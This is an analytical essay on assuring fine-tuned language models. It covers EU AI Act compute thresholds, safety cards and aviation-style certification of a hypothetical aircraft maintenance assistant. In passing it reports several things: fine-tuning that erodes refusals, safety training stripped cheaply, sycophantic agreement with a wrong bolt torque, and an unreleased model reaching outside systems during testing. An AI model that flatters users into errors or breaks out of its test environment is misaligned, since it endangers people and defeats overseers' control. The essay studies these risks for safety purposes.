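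The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images, among other changes, but none to the rule on modifiers. (Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page gives 18 July 2025.)

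### Nine times the threshold

If Kimi's training took compute *B* and this was a quarter of the total, Cursor's own training took 3*B*, which is nine times the threshold of *B*/3. A modifier exceeds the threshold whenever the base model accounts for less than three-quarters of the total compute.

The result does not depend on Robinson's figure being precise. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. If Cursor's share were 30 percent lower than stated and Kimi's 30 percent higher, the ratio would be 2.1 to 1.3, still almost five times the threshold.

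This depends on what Robinson counted. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, and the guidelines do not specify how much of this counts. Even so, if Kimi's figure stayed the same, Cursor would have to exclude eight-ninths of its compute to get down to the threshold.

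Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, however much compute their training took. Composer 2 specialises in programming, and VentureBeat found no indication that Cursor offered it outside its own product. But a model inside an app still counts as on the market, and the Commission treats code as a kind of text. Composer 2 can also search the web and answer questions, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed.

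The ratio also does not show whether Composer 2 has systemic risk, since Robinson gave no absolute amounts. To assess this, the Commission adds the compute used to train the inherited weights to the derived model's total, which would make Composer 2's total four times Kimi's. If Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, Composer 2 would pass the 10²⁵ threshold even if Kimi had not. Cursor would then have the fuller set of duties for models with systemic risk.

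Cursor probably became a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the EU, judging by the public figures, but those figures do not show that it broke any rule. A provider's duties already applied in March 2026, though the Commission could not yet issue fines.

### Small runs and large effects

Most fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a base model on 15 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes it with LoRA on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in all. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of tokens, and the size is the same in both runs, so only the token counts matter. The company would need about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over six million times as many as it used. Yet fine-tuning a Llama model on 1,600 ordinary instructions was enough to make it start helping with a bank robbery.

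| Modification | Compute compared with the original training | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, using Robinson's figure | 3 times as much | 9 times above |
| LoRA on 800,000 tokens (the example above) | About one part in 19 million | About 6 million times below |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | No further training | Below, whatever the effect |

The Commission defends using compute as the measure mainly on practical grounds. A single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and companies can estimate it fairly easily. A spokesperson told The Stack that the similar test for general-purpose models was fairly straightforward to apply. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's compute also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

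A test based on behaviour would be harder to run. Regulators would have to choose the questions and the judge, and both choices can change the result. Thousands of small companies would have to take the test before they knew whether the rules applied to them. If the test were based on compute instead, a company could usually work this out before it started training.

The main objection is that compute does not track changes in behaviour. The Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a model can stop refusing requests without any change in either. The guidelines justify the fuller duties for large modifications partly on the ground that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the systemic risk. But the experiments on refusals showed that developers cannot reliably foresee the effects of small modifications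 either.

A company can also calculate compute more easily than anyone else can check it. Outsiders could estimate Composer 2's position only because Fynn had noticed the identifier and Robinson then volunteered a ratio.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines do not specify whether a company has to add up its modifications over time. Four rounds of training, each with a tenth of the original compute, would together exceed the threshold, although no single round would. Orrick also notes that compute is not the only possible trigger. A small modification could therefore make a company a provider if it changed the model's capabilities or systemic risk enough, but the Commission gives no figures for judging such a case.

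The threshold is a sensible way to decide who should publish a summary of new training data, because a run that large will normally have used a lot of data, but it is a poor way to decide who should repeat the safety tests. The European Commission expected few modifiers to meet the threshold at first, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation.

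### What a base developer must pass on

Whether or not a fine-tuner becomes a provider, it may be entitled to information from the base model's developer. The Act requires the developer to give companies that build the model into their products:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the policy on acceptable use;
- its architecture, number of weights, and input and output formats;
- instructions for use, and the infrastructure and tools it needs;
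- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected them.

The developer keeps a fuller record, including the training process, compute and energy use, for the EU's AI Office to see on request. The information for companies is meant to explain the model's limitations as well as its capabilities. But the Commission's list does not mention an analysis of every known fault or a set of tests to repeat, both of which AC 20-148 requires from a supplier of reusable avionics software.

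The Act waives both sets of documentation for open models without systemic risk, provided that the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, the developer makes no money from access to it, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Commission reasons that open release already provides a high level of transparency, though it concedes that such a release need not reveal much about the data.

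A company that fine-tunes an open model may therefore have the weights but few records. It usually has a model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model on sites such as Hugging Face.

### Model cards and safety cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The amount of safety information depended much more on who made the model.

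Some of the counts probably overstate what the cards cover, because the researchers searched for keywords. They found 256 cards with terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But their list for that category includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities would have counted.

In many cards, developers also warned only vaguely that a model might produce harmful content, without saying what they had tested or when the safeguards failed. They rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had written the training data or scored the answers. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem. It matters because of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's traits even when the data seems unrelated to them.

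They propose a "safety card" for each open model. It would list the exact version of the base model, any continued pretraining or merging, and every model that supplied data or feedback. It would also record each stage of safety training, how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, through role-play or over several turns, and what nobody had tested. A card for Composer 2 would have had to list Kimi in its second section.

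The part on derived models states that safety results apply only to the release the developer tested, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card. It recommends testing safety again after any fine-tuning, however minor, with at least a spot check of key scenarios. The company in the LoRA example would therefore have work to do under the card, even though it would have none as a provider under the EU's compute threshold.

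A spot check is weak evidence because results can vary so much between two runs on the same data. The template also lists changes that require a new evaluation, including merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but it omits quantization, which alone brought back the censorship in R1 1776.

The card would be voluntary, and developers would fill it in themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that developers might report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. They also consider the objection that mandatory disclosures often burden companies without informing anyone. They reply that such failures mostly involve disclosures to consumers, whereas safety cards would be read by developers with the skill to use them.

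Even a card filled out honestly may have large gaps, because a fine-tuner can report only what the base model's developer has revealed. The template allows for this with boxes marked "Unknown" and space to describe what nobody could verify, so the next company in the chain would at least learn what the records are missing. Under DO-178C, an applicant who found the same kind of gap would have to fill it before the software could fly.

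## What equivalent assurance for a fine-tuned model would require

Suppose a company that maintains airliners wants an assistant for its mechanics. It downloads an open model already trained as an assistant and fine-tunes it with LoRA on 40,000 past questions and answers about one type of aircraft. It then rounds the weights to 8 bits so the model fits on a server in the hangar. When a mechanic describes a fault, the assistant searches the maintenance manual, explains what to do and drafts the work card, the form that records the job. The base model's developer has published a model card and a summary of the training data, but no list of the training documents and almost nothing about the safety training.

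DO-178C covers airborne software, so it would not apply to this tool, but a wrong answer could still affect an aircraft. If a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten an engine-mount bolt and the tool gives the figure for a different engine, the bolt may work loose in flight. Aviation's requirements for inherited software are therefore a fair test of the company's evidence.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

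Researchers from NASA, the FAA and industry have proposed replacing long lists of objectives with three "Overarching Properties" that a product must have. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them in detail, though his account is not official guidance:

- **Intent.** What the developers wrote down as the intended behaviour is correct and complete, judged against what people want the product to do.
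- **Correctness.** The product does what they wrote down, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An applicant would argue that its product has all three properties, using whatever evidence suits the technology. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) offers guidance on making and judging such arguments. The FAA research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) applies the properties to a trained machine-learning system at the highest design assurance level.

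The company might define the maintenance assistant's intended behaviour as giving the manual's steps and figures for a task, or telling the mechanic that the manual does not cover it. Mechanics and engineers can review this definition for gaps, which is most of what establishing intent requires. To assess correctness, the company can compare thousands of the assistant's answers with the manual.

Innocuity is much harder to show. An engineer could find mode 7 in the fuel display by tracing the code to its requirements. The assistant has no separate part to find, because the weights that help it answer a question about a bolt also help it write poems and flatter people. The company has to argue that the assistant's dispositions are harmless without having a complete list of them.

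Suppose the manual gives 60 newton-metres for a bolt and a mechanic writes, "It's 40, isn't it?" A base model that learned to please users may agree. The company can test for this by asking each question with and without a wrong suggestion, but it knows to do so only because sycophancy is a well-known fault. To show innocuity, it would also have to rule out harmful dispositions that nobody has thought of.

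The table shows how far the company could get with each of aviation's demands.

| Demand | What the company could show | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | A fingerprint of every file and setting | Very little |
| Supplier records | The base model's version and licence, and its own training data | Most of the base model's training history |
| Usage domain | A list of users, aircraft and tasks | A list of everything a mechanic might type |
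| Change impact analysis | A full retest after each change | Grounds for skipping any test of the model |
| Unused functions | Software that blocks unwanted kinds of output | Proof that no unwanted disposition affects permitted answers |
| Past performance | A count of checked answers for one version | Enough uses to support a low failure rate |
| Limits on harm | Automatic checks and a second person's inspection | Measurements of how often people catch errors |

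### The configuration and its records

Fixing the configuration is the easiest demand to meet. The company can compute a hash for each of the rounded weights, the system prompt, the chat template, the manual and the software that runs the model. A hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The company can also record settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. The server can then refuse to run any combination the company has not tested. With this check, Perplexity could not have tested one set of weights and sold another without noticing.

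The configuration should also include the assistant's tools. If the company later lets the assistant order spare parts, a wrong answer can have a new effect even though the weights are the same. A company that rents a closed model through an online service can keep its own prompt and tools unchanged, but it has to trust the developer not to change the weights.

The European space industry has a useful template for the supplier's records. ECSS's *Reuse of existing software* (2011), a handbook from the body that writes standards for European space projects, gives guidance on the Software Reuse File, in which a project records its analysis of any existing software it wants to use. The handbook pays special attention to commercial products that come without code or documentation. It divides the work into four phases, which the company could follow:

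- **Requirements.** The file states what the assistant needs from a base model and where each candidate falls short. One might handle English well but have a poor grasp of engineering drawings.
- **Assessment.** It gives the chosen model's developer, exact version, known relatives and known faults, with the reasons for choosing it.
- **Integration.** It records the check that the downloaded weights were the right ones, then the fine-tuning data, the random seed and the rounding method.
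- **Qualification.** It lists the tests and their results, and explains how the company made up for missing evidence.

ECSS also counts development tools as existing software. For the assistant, these would include the program that rounded the weights and any other model that wrote training answers or graded tests. Extending the rule to models is sensible because traits can pass from one model to another through training data. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace the same links forward from a misaligned model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. They would identify every later use of the model, such as generating data or scoring answers, so that they could undo its effects.

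Much of the assessment entry would still be marked "unknown". For missing evidence, the handbook covers testing, reverse engineering, service history and examination of the supplier's development process. An engineer cannot recover training documents from weights, and the base model's developer is not obliged to let a customer examine its process. The argument would therefore depend mostly on testing and service history.

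### Usage domain and changes

The company can narrow the usage domain by replacing part of the conversation with a form. If a mechanic selects one of 4 aircraft variants, one of 40 manual chapters and one of 12 kinds of symptom, there are 1,920 combinations, few enough to test them all. But mechanics will also need a text box for anything the form leaves out, and nobody can list everything they might type there. For those entries, the company can test the assistant on a sample of old fault reports, including misspelt and half-finished ones, and have it pass unfamiliar questions to an engineer.

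Change impact analysis would save the company little work on the model itself, because nobody can yet show which tests are safe to skip after fine-tuning. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories and judging whether film reviews were favourable. The share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

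They also built a reusable repair by weakening a model's safety on purpose, training a LoRA correction to restore it, and keeping the most useful layers of that correction. For each newly fine-tuned model, they used a few examples to adjust only the strength of the correction in each of those layers. This lowered compliance by an average of 11.5 points and left accuracy on the task nearly unchanged.

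The repair did not restore every model's original behavior. Qwen2.5-7B originally went along with 24 percent of one set of harmful requests, which rose to 33 percent after training on news stories and fell only to 31 percent after the repair. On another set, the repaired model did better than the original. A company that installs such a repair has changed the model again, so it has to test the result.

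Repeating the tests takes fairly little machine time. If the assistant takes two seconds to answer each of 20,000 test questions, one machine can finish in about 11 hours. Human review takes longer. If an engineer has to spend three minutes checking one answer in twenty, that adds 50 hours. The company can reasonably repeat all the tests after each retraining and limit its change impact analysis to the ordinary software around the model, where engineers can still trace what a change affects.

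### Counting answers without a failure

Suppose the company only wants to show that the assistant gives a dangerously wrong answer no more than once in 10,000 uses. The formula for failure-free hours, applied to uses instead, requires about 46,000 uses without a failure for 99 percent confidence. If 200 mechanics each ask ten questions a day, that takes 23 days.

This is a modest target, since a model that only just met it would give the hangar a dangerous answer every five days on average. To support a rate of one dangerous answer in a million uses, the company would need 4.6 million uses, which would take more than six years at the same pace.

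A use counts only if someone would have noticed a failure. If mechanics notice half of the dangerous answers, the company needs about 92,000 uses with no reported failure. Rare jobs also make up little of the total. If one question in a hundred concerns the landing gear, 46,000 uses include only about 460 such questions, enough to support a claimed failure rate no lower than one in a hundred for them.

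The count should return to zero whenever a change could alter what the model reads or writes. Retraining, new rounding, a reworded system prompt or a new search tool would all reset it, but a larger typeface on the screen would not. A revised manual page should reset the count at least for the tasks it affects. If the company updates the model every month, it collects at most about 60,000 uses of each version, so service history alone cannot support a claim of a failure rate below about one in 13,000.

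The company can recover some of the lost assurance by testing each update on old questions. Before the update, it could put 46,000 questions from earlier months to the new version and compare the answers with ones that engineers have checked. If the test found no errors, it would support the same one-in-10,000 rate, as long as future questions resemble the old ones. But the company must keep those questions out of the training data, or the model may have memorised the answers.

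### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the mechanic misses one in ten of these errors, and an inspector who checks the finished job misses one in ten of those that remain. If the mechanic and the inspector miss errors independently, one answer in a million leads to an error that reaches an aircraft. At 2,000 answers a day, that is one error every 500 days.

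The assistant's and the inspector's mistakes may well not be independent. If the inspector checks the bolt against a work card that the assistant drafted, the card will show the same wrong figure and the bolt will pass inspection. One error would then get through every 50 days. The inspector has to work from the manual itself, just as a monitor for the fuel display needed its own way of calculating the fuel on board.

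The one-in-ten figures are invented, and the company would have to measure its own. It could put wrong answers into training exercises and count how many its staff catch. It should repeat the exercise from time to time, since people may check less carefully after months of correct answers.

In a better design, the assistant would only choose a task from the manual. Ordinary software would check that the approved page for that task applies to the aircraft in the hangar, then show it. The mechanic would never see text written by the model, so the assistant would no longer supply any dangerous figures. Most of the base model's unused functions would then be unable to affect the aircraft, which would make innocuity much easier to argue. The assistant could still choose a plausible but wrong task, perhaps because of a disposition it inherited, so the company would concentrate its tests and inspections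 on that error.

### When laboratories test a model again

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists times when developers evaluate their models, such as during training, before deployment and after deployment. The most important question for a fine-tuner is what happens after a later change to the model.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk of a model covered by the EU's AI Act, it reassesses the model and updates its safety report as needed. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or connection to other systems that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most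 capable models. That review need not lead to an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to decide whether it needs to do more.

Someone therefore has to judge a change material before the full assessment begins. Under DO-178C, engineers analyse every change, partly to find out whether it is material. The experiments on refusals suggest that the aviation approach is safer for models, because a small training run on harmless data can have a large effect that nobody would predict.

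The framework would also help little with the maintenance assistant. It has no rule for versions that customers fine-tune, and it covers severe harm from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. A wrong figure for an engine bolt fits none of those categories, even if it caused a crash that killed more than 50 people, which is one of the thresholds in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk.

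When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. The maintenance company could usefully do the same, listing a new rounding method, a new aircraft variant and a mechanic's report of a wrong page.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test.

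The new approach relies on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. According to 凤凰网, several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the run.

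OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers a model's path from research through staff use to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to each new stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. Before staff can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. The maintenance company could replay its mechanics' questions in much the same way.

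Outsiders now check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. Aviation has long required independent checkers for its most critical software, but a small fine-tuner may struggle to find or afford them.

Safety cases could suit the maintenance assistant well, because the company can write one for a particular hangar, aircraft and set of checks. But much of the work on safety cases is aimed at the laboratories. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes companies that build products on frontier systems from its definition of a developer. If a laboratory's case covers only the model it released, the fine-tuner has to cover everything that changed afterwards.

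### Building safety into pretraining

A base model's developer could also supply a component whose safeguards survive fine-tuning better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. SafeLM's developers had rewritten part of its pretraining text, turning moderately unsafe web pages into safer versions with more context, and the worst pages into refusals and educational articles.

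Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. Both were then trained as assistants, with the same safety training, and behaved well at first. After further training on school mathematics, the ordinary model went along with many more harmful requests, while SafeLM mostly kept its safeguards. But SafeLM was much weaker in general ability.

To avoid that drawback, the researchers used SafeLM as a teacher for ordinary models. The ordinary model, called the student, writes an answer to a safety prompt, and at each token the training program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's, the penalty is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the student's most likely tokens.

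If the student assigns 80 percent probability to "Sure" and 20 percent to "Sorry", while the teacher assigns 10 and 90 percent, the penalty is 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It falls to zero when their probabilities match. Because the student generates the answers, the teacher's probabilities correct mistakes that the student would make.

| Model with 1.7 billion weights | Rise in compliance with harmful requests after later fine-tuning | Average score on three ability tests |
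|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining and safety training | 11.6 points | Not given here |
| Student taught by SafeLM | 5.0 points | 48% |
| SafeLM itself | Small | 27% |

The same small teacher also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. These promising results would give a maintenance company good reason to choose a base model with safety in its pretraining over an otherwise equal one without it. The company would still have to repeat its safety tests, because a rise of five points is not negligible. It would also need to list the teacher in the reuse file, since a student might pick up other traits from it.

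The tests measured whether models help with harmful requests. A base model that firmly refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still agree with a mechanic who has the wrong figure for a bolt. Equivalent assurance for the maintenance assistant would require a base model that stays accurate and willing to contradict the user after fine-tuning, and these experiments did not measure either.

### What should a certifier approve?

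Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the new data, so a regulator that certified the base model once and then checked only what each company changed could miss faults. AC 20-148 takes this approach to reusable avionics software, but an acceptance letter covers only the unchanged component. Certifying the base model once would still spare the hundreds of companies that may build on it from all searching for the same faults, and the developer has the records and staff to do that search properly.

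Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of an open base model is weak evidence about the models derived from it. Much of their evidence concerns deliberate sabotage. In one case they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. An honest maintenance company would not do that, so this evidence matters less for its assistant than the experiments in which harmless training weakened refusals. But both kinds of evidence imply that a base model's test results cannot replace tests of the product.

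Certifying only the finished system would be simpler. The company would test the exact weights, prompt and tools that mechanics will use, and it could not rely on someone else's certificate. But testing alone can show only that failure rates are modestly low, and searches for hidden behaviour work much better with training records, which base developers would then have little reason to keep or share.

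The most cautious choice is to keep fine-tuned language models out of functions where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at Levels A and B has this effect in aircraft. But people make mistakes too, and a ban could lead to deaths if a good assistant helps tired mechanics find the right page. This is a strong argument for trying the assistant with the inspections still in place, so that the company can compare error rates with and without it. Nobody has made that comparison yet, so the argument for letting the assistant replace an inspection is weak.

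For now, a certifier should keep fine-tuned language models out of the most critical functions and approve other uses one finished system at a time, and only with the base developer's records. A certificate for the base model would be useful mainly for obtaining those records. The maintenance assistant could qualify under these terms if it only chose pages from the manual, the base developer supplied the missing history, and an inspector checked each safety-critical job independently. The company would need a new safety assessment if it later wanted to drop the inspection because the assistant had performed well, since the inspection was part of the reason for treating the assistant as less critical.
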